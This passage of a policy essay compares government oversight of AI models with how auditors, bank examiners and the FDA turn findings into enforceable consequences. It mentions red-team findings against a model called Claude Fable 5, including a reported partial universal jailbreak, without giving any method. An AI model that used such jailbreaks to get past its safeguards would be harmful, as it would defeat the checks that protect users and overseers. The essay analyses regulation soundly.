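Critics with different views of regulation have attacked this uncertainty. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down an American developer whenever a vulnerability is found in its model, since every model has them. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of government oversight, calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage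 foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones.

The lack of a standard also makes it hard to tell a security decision from a political one. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the action against Anthropic. This does not prove retaliation, but Commerce could have answered that accusation if it had published its criteria and applied them to every developer.

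Rasser argues that the country needs both a credible evaluator and a legal power to act on the evaluator's findings, and proposes a law with graded responses. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring, while a dangerous capability behind weak safeguards could justify temporary limits on access. For an acute threat, a new agency would review the evidence within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. The agency would have to justify the order in writing within 30 days, and courts could review it.

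Seventy-two hours may be too long if attackers are already using a jailbreak, and too short to examine a new model properly. Rasser replies that the agency would only need to check a specific claim against its results from testing the model before release. That would work only if developers had to submit their models for this testing, so Rasser wants it to be mandatory.

The critics have the better argument. An emergency sometimes justifies acting before all the evidence is in, but not keeping the standard secret or leaving a company with no clear way to contest the evidence afterwards. Congress could require officials to give reasons and still preserve most of the speed that Kessler values. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill that would require testing of certain models before deployment. The president still prefers voluntary promises. In September he asked the leading companies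 for "tremendous self-policing" under a new safety pact, ABC News reported, and his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

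## How does finance turn a finding into a consequence?

Finance has two systems for turning findings into consequences. An auditor publishes an opinion that investors, lenders, stock exchanges and regulators act on, but cannot order the company to do anything. A bank examiner publishes very little, but works for an agency that can order the bank to change. CAISI neither publishes an opinion that such parties act on nor has the power to order changes.

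### The auditor's opinion

The accounting rules for most American companies come from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose standards the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditing. An auditor therefore judges a company's accounts against criteria that neither the auditor nor the company wrote. The auditor can give one of four opinions. Suppose a manufacturer values its unsold goods at $50 million, but the auditor thinks they are worth $30 million.

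| Opinion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The manufacturer changes the figure to $30 million |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a specific matter | It keeps the $50 million, but the rest of the accounts are sound |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair | The error hides heavy losses and distorts the whole picture |
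| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence to form an opinion | The manufacturer keeps the auditor out of its warehouses |

Investors in American listed companies almost always see an unqualified opinion on the accounts, because the SEC's staff generally do not accept qualified opinions, adverse opinions or disclaimers. The auditor's objection has its main effect before the accounts are filed. Managers who learn that they won't get an unqualified opinion can correct the disputed figure, persuade the auditor, or miss the legal deadline for filing. The public may never hear about the disagreement, but the auditor, unlike CAISI, can point to a deadline and a legal requirement.

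An unqualified opinion can still come with a warning. The auditor must consider whether there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for about another year (“continue as a going concern”). If there is, the auditor adds a paragraph saying so. No regulator has to respond, but many private loan agreements let the lender demand early repayment when an audit report contains this warning. The warning can also hasten the company's failure, which gives auditors a reason to hesitate before issuing it.

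### Weak controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, covers the process that produces the accounts. Managers must assess every year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work. One common control bars the employee who orders goods from also approving the payment. The auditor must give a separate opinion on the controls, though many smaller and newly listed companies are exempt from this requirement.

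A material weakness is a flaw in a company's financial controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or catch a material error in time, whether or not one has happened. If there is even one, managers cannot call the controls effective, and the auditor must give an adverse opinion on them, even if the accounts are correct. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was a similar finding, since it pointed to a flaw that no attacker was known to have used. But no published rule determined how this finding should affect the release.

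Section 404 does not set a deadline for repairing a weakness. A separate provision requires listed companies to keep adequate accounting controls, and the SEC sometimes uses it against companies that disclose the same problems year after year. In January 2019 it charged four companies that had failed to maintain proper controls for seven to ten years in a row. Disclosure alone had not made them fix the problem, and they settled for mild penalties of $35,000 to $200,000.

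### How a bad result spreads

Super Micro Computer, an American company that makes servers for AI data centres, shows how several of these consequences connect. Its auditor, EY, resigned in October 2024 during the yearly audit, saying it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". A listed company must report its auditor's departure within four business days and describe any disagreements between them. The auditor then writes a letter stating whether it accepts the company's account. Super Micro's shares fell by about a third the day the news came out.

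The company could not file its annual report without an auditor, and the report was already late, which broke Nasdaq's listing rules. Nasdaq had delisted Super Micro in 2018 for filing late and relisted it in 2020. That year the company paid the SEC $17.5 million to settle charges that it had recorded revenue too early. This time Nasdaq gave it until February 25, 2025. A new auditor, BDO, finished the work, and Super Micro filed on the last day. BDO gave an unqualified opinion on the accounts and an adverse opinion on the controls, and the company kept its listing. It operated throughout, and no government agency needed to issue an order.

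A company that discovers a material error in its published accounts must announce within four business days that investors should no longer rely on them, and then issue corrected accounts, called a restatement. Stock exchange rules require the company to recover any excess bonuses that its executives received because of the error, even if they were not to blame. If the SEC suspects fraud, it can seek fines and ask a court to bar the people responsible from running listed companies. In serious cases where a company has failed to file accounts, the SEC can revoke the registration of its shares, after which brokers can no longer trade them.

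### When the auditor finds an illegal act

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act sets out what an auditor must do after coming across a possible illegal act:

1. The auditor judges whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor makes sure that managers and the board's audit committee know about it.
2. The auditor then considers whether the act materially affects the accounts, whether managers and the board have failed to deal with it properly, and whether that failure would justify a modified opinion or a resignation. If all three are true, the auditor reports this to the full board.
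3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC, even if it resigns.

The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what that report contains. This matters because the auditor is exposing a client that pays its fees. The published terms of the AI testing agreements include no similar procedure.

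Even an unqualified opinion can be wrong. Auditors examine samples of transactions, and managers who work together can forge the documents behind them. The German payments company Wirecard received unqualified opinions for years before it collapsed.

### Who checks the auditors?

The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers, and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. They also examine how the firm controls the quality of its work.

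The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, without naming the client. It keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret at first, and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

For serious violations, the PCAOB can fine an audit firm, bar individuals from auditing listed companies, or revoke the firm's registration, which it needs to audit those companies. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Disciplinary hearings are normally private, so investors may keep relying on a firm for years without knowing that it is contesting charges.

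The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its budget and standards. In January 2026 it appointed four new members, including the chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) puts the budget at $362.1 million, down 9.4% from the year before. Most of it comes from a fee on listed companies. The PCAOB still has about 36 times as much money as CAISI.

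In June, Logothetis outlined plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In September, the board eased QC 1000, its new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes on November 2, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell (2026), *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The PCAOB has also divided its enforcement staff into five units, including one for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI (Bramwell (2026), *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

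CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that inspectors may be under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. It quotes a major law firm as saying there has "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings. The article bases its argument partly on staff cuts and the board's closeness to the SEC's leadership, which make such pressure plausible but do not prove it. The PCAOB's powers have not changed, so outsiders may find it hard to tell if its inspectors become more lenient.

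### What bank examiners can demand

Federal bank examiners can look into any of a bank's affairs. The law generally requires a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller, healthy banks. A bank that gives its supervisor a privileged document keeps the privilege against outsiders. This removes fear of lawsuits as a reason to withhold information, a reason AI developers still have.

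Three federal agencies share responsibility for supervising banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises other state banks and the companies that own banks. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted a joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), on when examiners may demand changes. It took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join but adopted comparable standards through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes.

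Under the joint rule and the banking statute behind it, 12 U.S.C. 1818, the consequences become heavier as the problem becomes more serious:

| Measure | Main grounds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness too minor for a formal demand | The bank decides whether to act |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or a violation of banking law | The board must hear about it, and the bank must correct it |
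| Cease-and-desist order | An "unsafe or unsound" practice, meaning an imprudent one that is likely to cause material financial harm, or a violation of law | The bank must stop and may have to repair the damage |
| Temporary order | A practice likely to cause insolvency or similar damage before normal proceedings end | The bank must obey at once |
| End of deposit insurance | Unsafe or unsound practices, among other grounds | The bank loses something that few banks could survive without |

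Like a CAISI report, an MRA is not itself a binding order. The bank must act on it, but the agencies state that failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. To get a binding order, they must show that the underlying problem meets the stricter test. CAISI has no stricter measure available, whereas a bank that ignores an MRA knows that the same agency may issue an order, and that the statute allows fines, before inflation adjustments, of up to $25,000 a day for some reckless conduct.

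The agencies declined to define material harm in dollars. Examiners must judge it from "objective facts and sound reasoning" and explain their basis to the bank. The threshold is lower for banks with riskier or more complex businesses. The agencies give the example of outdated operating systems, which attackers often exploit to shut down a bank's services. A technical flaw can therefore justify a formal demand if it could lead to large enough losses.

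Supporters of the rule complained that examiners had been spending too much of banks' time on paperwork and making policy privately, one bank at a time. Opponents replied that poor procedures are often an early sign of danger, and that examiners will now have to wait too long to act. The agencies answered that an MRA requires a lower probability of harm than an order, and that examiners could have issued an MRA in 2022 over Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates. The opponents' concern is still reasonable, because a bad procedure can be obvious long before anyone can connect it to a material loss. Harm to customers can justify an MRA without a threat to the bank's finances, but only if the bank has broken the law.

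### Orders and their limits

Most orders are consent orders, in which the bank agrees to the terms and gives up its right to a hearing. The terms can be severe without closing the bank. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Customers kept their accounts while the bank improved its management and controls. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025.

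Congress has made some other consequences nearly automatic. A bank whose capital falls below set levels must limit its growth and generally cannot pay dividends. If its capital almost runs out, its regulator generally has 90 days to put it into receivership, in which the FDIC takes over the bank and sells it or winds it down.

A bank that does not consent to an order can argue its case before an administrative judge and then appeal to a federal court. In 1981 an appeals court overturned an order against Gulf Federal, a savings and loan association. The regulator had argued that unfair terms in the association's loan contracts could damage public confidence, but the court said this reasoning "would result in open-ended supervision". Banks gained a possible argument against fines in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people facing SEC fines for fraud have a right to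 a jury.

A temporary order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it, so bank supervisors can act as quickly as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic. But the statute describes the danger supervisors must find before issuing an order, and the bank has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend it. Lutnick's letter had no comparable published test for an AI model behind it, and there was no special procedure for challenging it in court.

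Supervisors' findings are mostly confidential, and a bank generally may not reveal a matter requiring attention (MRA), though final orders are normally public. Secrecy helps examiners get candid answers and avoids frightening depositors into withdrawals, but it also prevents investors from checking whether examiners are too strict, too lenient or too slow. Secrecy is less damaging in banking than in AI testing because bank supervisors can make a bank act without public pressure.

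### A stress test, worked through

The Federal Reserve's stress test is the clearest example in bank supervision of a test that leads to a consequence. It estimates how much capital a large bank would lose in a severe hypothetical recession. The main measure is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is roughly the shareholders' money that can absorb losses divided by the bank's risk-weighted assets.

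The test result sets the bank's stress capital buffer. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Releases Results of Stress Tests*, the calculation starts with the largest fall in the ratio during the imaginary recession and adds the planned dividends for four quarters:

buffer = largest fall in CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%

Dividends count as a share of risk-weighted assets. Citigroup's buffer in 2026 still comes from the 2025 test, and the steps are:

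1. Citigroup started with a ratio of 13.6%, according to *Citi leads US banks in lowballing capital hit in stress test*, an article from Risk.net.
2. The Federal Reserve projected that the ratio would fall to 10.4% at its lowest point, as Banking Dive (2025) reported. That is a loss of 3.2 percentage points.
3. The official buffer was 3.6%, so planned dividends must have added about 0.4 points.
4. Every large bank needs a minimum of 4.5%, and Citigroup needs another 3.5% because its failure could damage the global financial system. Its total requirement is therefore 4.5 + 3.6 + 3.5 = 11.6%, the figure in the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

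The buffer limits what a bank may pay out. The Federal Reserve's capital rule compares the bank's actual ratio with its requirement. If the ratio falls below the requirement, the bank can use only part of its recent income for dividends, share buybacks and discretionary executive bonuses. Citigroup's buffer and surcharge add up to 7.1 points, which the rule divides into four equal bands:

| Citigroup's actual CET1 ratio (rounded) | Most it may pay out, as a share of eligible income |
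|---|---|
| Above 11.6% | No limit under this rule |
| 9.8% to 11.6% | 60% |
| 8.1% to 9.8% | 40% |
| 6.3% to 8.1% | 20% |
| 6.3% or less | Nothing |

Citigroup's actual ratio was 13.4% in March 2025, 1.8 points above the new requirement, and Citi (2025) announced plans to raise its dividend. If the imaginary recession happened and the ratio fell to 10.4%, the bank could pay out at most 60% of its eligible income. That amount might be very small, because the rule bases eligible income on the previous four quarters, when the bank would probably have been losing money.

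The rule sets the consequence in advance, and a worse result produces a larger buffer. The Federal Reserve therefore does not have to accuse the bank of anything or negotiate a response. In the 2026 list, buffers range from the 2.5% minimum to 11.5% for DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American holding company. American Express is at the minimum because its projected ratio fell only from 10.5% to 9.4%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Appendix A*.

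Who runs the test also matters. Citigroup projected that its ratio would fall only to 12%. With the same dividends, that would have given a buffer of 2.0%, which the rule would have raised to the 2.5% minimum. The total requirement would have been 10.5% instead of 11.6%, a difference of $11 billion of capital for every $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Either projection could be wrong, but Citigroup had a financial interest in projecting the smaller loss.

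The Federal Reserve decided in February 2026 to keep existing buffers until 2027 so that it could take public comments on its stress test models. On September 30 it decided that, from 2028, each buffer will depend on the average of a bank's two latest tests, as the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) explains. It will also invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. Banking groups had sued in 2024 to make the process more open. Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. A bank should be able to question a calculation that restricts its dividends, but a bank that knows the test too well can prepare for it without becoming safer. AI developers cannot prepare this way for the NSA's classified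 benchmark for AI models, but they cannot question it either.

### Rules for the models that banks use

Banks use models for tasks such as predicting which borrowers will repay. The main American guidance on these models was a 2011 document known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, until the three banking agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still describes good practice in developing, testing and monitoring models. It also covers validation, which includes checking that a model's design makes sense and comparing its predictions with what happened. These principles also apply to models that a bank buys from another company.

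The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applications but not a chatbot that summarises them for a loan officer. The agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

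Despite the exclusion, examiners could still issue an MRA over a bank's chatbot if it could cause material financial losses or led the bank to break the law. But they would have no specific guidance on what a proper test of the chatbot involves.

Examiners may also be able to inspect some of the developer's work directly. The Bank Service Company Act lets the agencies examine bookkeeping, statistical work and similar functions that outside companies perform for banks, as if the banks did the work themselves. It is unclear whether running a general-purpose AI model for a bank would count. If it did, examiners could inspect that service without the developer's consent, but not the developer's services to other customers or a model that no bank had yet used.

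## How does medicine turn a finding into a consequence?

The strongest check in medicine comes before a product is sold. In the United States, a company cannot lawfully sell a new prescription drug or a high-risk medical device until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, based on evidence the company must provide. Once the product is on sale, the company must report serious harm to the FDA, which can respond with measures ranging from a letter to a court case. These powers cover an AI product only if it counts as a medical device, and so far they have not covered the general chatbots that people ask about their health.

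### Thirty days before a drug trial

Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends the FDA an application describing the drug, the laboratory and animal results, and the planned trial. According to an FDA procedures manual, the trial can begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless officials allow it sooner or impose a clinical hold.

A clinical hold is an FDA order to delay a planned trial or suspend one that has started. The company may not give the drug to anyone in a planned trial. In a trial that has started, it may not put any new patients on the drug, and those already taking it must generally stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

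The grounds for a hold are public. For the earliest trials, they include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. For later trials, the FDA can also impose a hold if the design plainly cannot answer the trial's question. Officials normally try to settle the problem with the company first, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. They can impose a hold by telephone, but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply, a deadline Congress set by law in 1997, according to the Federal Register (1998). Drug regulators already use a procedure much like the one Rasser proposes for AI, with a fast order first and written reasons soon after.

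The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are a maximum, and the order gives the agencies no power to stop a release. A drug company has to wait 30 days before starting a trial unless the FDA shortens the wait, and the FDA can put the trial on hold if it finds an unreasonable risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), FDA comments on a trial that come without a hold are "solely advisory", which is roughly the status of everything CAISI tells a developer.

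The 30-day period also covers only the decision to start testing on people. To sell the drug, the company needs "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that the drug works, and the FDA usually takes ten months or more to review a standard application. An AI developer can go from a government test to a worldwide release without a second review.

### Three routes to market for devices

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I (low risk), powered wheelchairs in Class II (moderate) and pacemakers in Class III (high). Makers in every class must register, report harm and follow rules on quality management, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most Class I devices can then go on sale without a review. Most others take one of three routes:

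| Route | Devices | What the maker must show | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), named after a section of the law | Mostly Class II, similar to a device already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the older device | Performance tests and a comparison with the older device, sometimes with clinical data |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | That general rules, plus any special ones for this kind of device, make it reasonably safe and effective | Performance tests, often with clinical data |
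| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective | Usually clinical trials, plus a review of manufacturing |

A De Novo decision opens the 510(k) route to later products. In 2018 the FDA used De Novo to authorise ContaCT, a program from Viz.ai that alerts a specialist when a brain scan suggests a stroke. That decision created a category for software that moves urgent scans up the queue, and competitors could then use the 510(k) route by comparing their products with ContaCT.

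Reviews in this category can be quick. The FDA (2025) cleared one such program, Annalise Enterprise, six days after receiving the application, probably because the application covered a modest change to software the agency already knew. The review of a program from the company Radlogics that flags collapsed lungs took more than four months in 2019 and 2020, according to the FDA's public record.

*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices reached 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. None of them uses generative AI. When the list had 1,247 entries, 96% of the devices had come through the 510(k) route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. "FDA-approved AI" is usually the wrong phrase, because the FDA has cleared most of these products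 as comparable to an older device.

Anthropic defended Claude Fable 5 with a similar comparison to existing models, but only after the ban. A device maker has to name the older device, submit the comparison and persuade a reviewer before it can sell the new one. But equivalence is a weak standard for a fast-moving technology, because many small changes can add up to a product very unlike the first one.

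### After the product is on sale

Companies and hospitals have to bring bad news to the FDA, often against their own interest. The main deadlines are:

- **Drug companies** have 15 days to report a side effect that is both serious and unexpected.
- **Device makers** have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. They have five working days if the problem needs urgent action to prevent substantial harm.
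- **Hospitals** have ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused to the FDA and the maker. They report serious injuries to the maker.

Nobody has to prove that the product caused the harm before reporting it, and a report is not an admission of fault.

The FDA can also inspect a company's sites and records. Inspectors leave a list of observations, which requires nothing by itself, but a company that ignores it can expect the agency to go further:

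| Measure | Main grounds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Significant violations of the law | The FDA publishes the letter and normally asks for a reply within 15 working days |
| Ordered study | New safety information about a drug, or a device whose failure could do serious harm | The company must collect more data and submit them |
| Voluntary recall | A product that breaks the law or endangers people | The company removes or corrects the product |
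| Recall order for a device | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | The company must stop distribution and warn users, and the FDA can require a recall after offering a hearing |
| Withdrawal of approval | Evidence that the product is unsafe or does not work, among other grounds | Lawful sales end, normally after the company has had a chance to be heard |
| Seizure or injunction | A product that violates the law | A court lets marshals take the goods, or orders the company to stop |

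Most recalls are voluntary, and the FDA has rarely used its power to order one for a device. It has no such power over most ordinary drugs. Companies usually cooperate anyway, because the FDA can warn the public and ask the Justice Department to go to court, and because patients who are later hurt can sue. A drug company therefore faces much more pressure to make a voluntary recall than an AI developer faces to make a voluntary repair.

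The process can still be slow. In June 2021, Philips Respironics recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and patients could inhale it. The FDA decided that the company was not reaching enough patients, and in March 2022 ordered it to notify them properly. In April 2024, nearly three years after the recall, a court approved a settlement restricting the company's sales of new machines in the United States until it met a list of conditions.

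Withdrawing an approval can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that its maker run a further trial. The results of that trial appeared in 2019 and showed no benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company asked for a hearing, and the approval ended in April 2023. The health secretary can suspend an approval at once if the drug poses an imminent hazard, but a drug that is only ineffective stays on sale until the proceedings end.

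Most AI devices have a 510(k) clearance, which is legally harder to take back. The FDA cleared a knee implant called Menaflex in 2008, later decided that this was a mistake, and rescinded the clearance. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency should instead have used the formal process for moving a device into a different class. The FDA can still seek a recall or go to court over a dangerous device that has a valid clearance.

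### Europe's notified bodies

In the European Union, notified bodies certify devices and national authorities enforce the law. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that an EU state designates to assess products before they carry the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules. The maker chooses and pays the notified body. Most low-risk devices don't need one, but EU rules generally put software that informs a diagnosis in a higher class that does.

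The notified body audits the maker's quality management and reviews the technical and clinical evidence. It checks the file of each Class III device and a sample of files for most devices in the middle classes. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The European Commission proposed removing that limit in December 2025. The notified body returns at least once a year and makes at least one unannounced visit every five years. A maker cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and has to disclose earlier applications, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient one.

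When a maker no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the maker fixes the problem by a deadline. Without a valid certificate, the maker cannot put more of the devices on the EU market. A private body can therefore impose a heavy commercial penalty, but only because EU law requires the certificate.

A notified body has no power over devices that hospitals already own, and makers can deceive it, as the French company PIP did when it filled breast implants with industrial silicone. National authorities can inspect importers and distributors as well as makers, seize products, order a correction or recall, and ban sales. If one country restricts a dangerous device, it must tell the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within two months, the other member states must take matching measures.

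Makers must report serious incidents to these authorities within 15 days, or 10 days for a death and two days for a serious public health threat. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefits and risks. This second duty suits AI well, because a model's accuracy can decline through many small errors, none of which would justify a report on its own.

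### A program that reads brain scans

The FDA's device rules assume that a product stays much the same after its review, but companies retrain AI software. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the planned changes, the methods for developing and checking them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA finalised its recommendations for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

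Suppose a company makes a program that checks head CT scans for bleeding and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. This example uses real rules but an invented company and figures.

**Authorisation.** The program is a Class II device, so the company files a 510(k) comparing it with an older program of the same kind. The company reports a sensitivity of 93%, meaning the program flags 93 of every 100 scans that show bleeding, and a specificity of 91%, meaning it leaves 91 of every 100 other scans unflagged. The 510(k) includes a change control plan for retraining the program on scans from new scanner brands. A new version must reach at least 92% sensitivity and 90% specificity on test scans that the developers have not used in training. The plan needs both limits because a program could catch every bleed by flagging every scan. The FDA clears the program and authorises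 the plan.

A year later the company retrains the program for a new brand of scanner, a change its plan covers. The new version scores 94% and 91%, so the company records the results, updates the instructions and releases the program without asking the FDA again. If the company wanted the program to find skull fractures too, it would need a new 510(k), because the plan does not cover that use.

A hospital group then changes the software that turns its scanners' raw data into images, and the program's sensitivity there drops from 94% to 81%. In a month with 100 bleeds, it now misses 19 instead of 6. Radiologists still read every scan, but the scans with missed bleeds wait in the ordinary queue, and one patient dies after a delay.

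If the hospital suspects the program contributed, it has ten working days to tell the FDA and the company. The company then has 30 days to file its own report, or five working days if it decides urgent action is necessary. The FDA lets makers of many devices combine similar malfunctions in periodic summaries, but its classification page lists this type of software as ineligible, so each reportable malfunction needs its own report.

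The company tells hospitals not to rely on the program with the new images and prepares a repaired version. Device law counts this correction as a recall, even though nobody sends anything back. The company must report it to the FDA within ten working days of starting, because it is meant to reduce a risk to health. If the change control plan covers new image-processing software and the repaired version passes its tests, the company can release it under the plan. Otherwise it may need a new clearance.

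If the company refuses, the FDA can inspect the company's complaint files and publish a warning letter. If the agency finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, it can order the company to stop distributing the program and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The company can contest the order before the FDA turns it into a mandatory recall. The Justice Department can also ask a court for an injunction.

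All these steps depend on somebody noticing the fall in accuracy. A radiologist who sees one missed bleed has little reason to suspect a trend, and no general rule defines how large a loss of accuracy counts as a malfunction. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening". Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA can impose far heavier consequences than CAISI, but it may learn of a decline later than a team that regularly tests the product.

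### Where the FDA's powers stop

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including administrative tools, patient records and some programs that advise doctors. An advisory program is excluded only if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works from ordinary medical information, supports a health professional's decision, and lets that person check the basis for its advice.

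The FDA relaxed its policy on these programs in January 2026. Under its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The agency illustrates the boundary with pairs of examples:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still oversees it as a device |
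|---|---|
| Estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from smoking history, blood pressure and similar facts | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a report, including a diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the scan itself to produce the findings |
| Recommends a care plan for chronic back pain | Recommends a care plan for back pain after an injury that may need immediate treatment |

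A program that reads scans therefore stays under FDA oversight, while one that reads the radiologist's notes may not, even if both suggest the same wrong diagnosis. An opaque language model could still fail the fourth condition, because the FDA expects doctors to get a plain description of the method, the data and the validation results. The guidance is not binding, so the agency could change its approach. It issued this policy and a companion policy on wellness products without first seeking public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size.

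The FDA's legal powers give customers little protection if the agency stops using them. Its wellness policy covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. In July 2025, the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, for selling a blood pressure feature without clearance. Months later, the policy was widened to include some wearable devices that estimate blood pressure, provided they don't claim to diagnose disease, replace an authorised device or guide treatment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026). Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026) describes the new policy as a departure from the agency's 2025 position.

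General chatbots are the largest gap. FDA guidance classes software that supports or gives medical recommendations to patients as a device, yet MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the agency's purview. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said in January that companies could offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

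*AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's health law centre, the Petrie-Flom Center, argues that ChatGPT Health, which draws on users' own health records, should count as a medical device even though OpenAI says it is not a diagnostic tool. The argument is strong for that product, because the FDA can look beyond a company's disclaimer to how the company designs and promotes the software. It is weaker for an ordinary chatbot that answers medical questions among thousands of others, because the legal definition of a device depends on intended use.

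Even companies that want FDA authorisation for generative AI don't yet know what evidence they will need. The agency has given several such products breakthrough designation, which offers closer contact with reviewers and prioritised review but does not permit sales. One of them is Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). A pilot programme called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real patients without authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

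In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that compares assessing generative AI to training doctors. A product would first be tested on benchmarks, then be shown to work as intended in clinical use, and the company would keep monitoring it after release. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would bring useful products to patients sooner, but monitoring after release is already the weaker part of the system. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the FDA has not said whether the paper's ideas would need new legislation.

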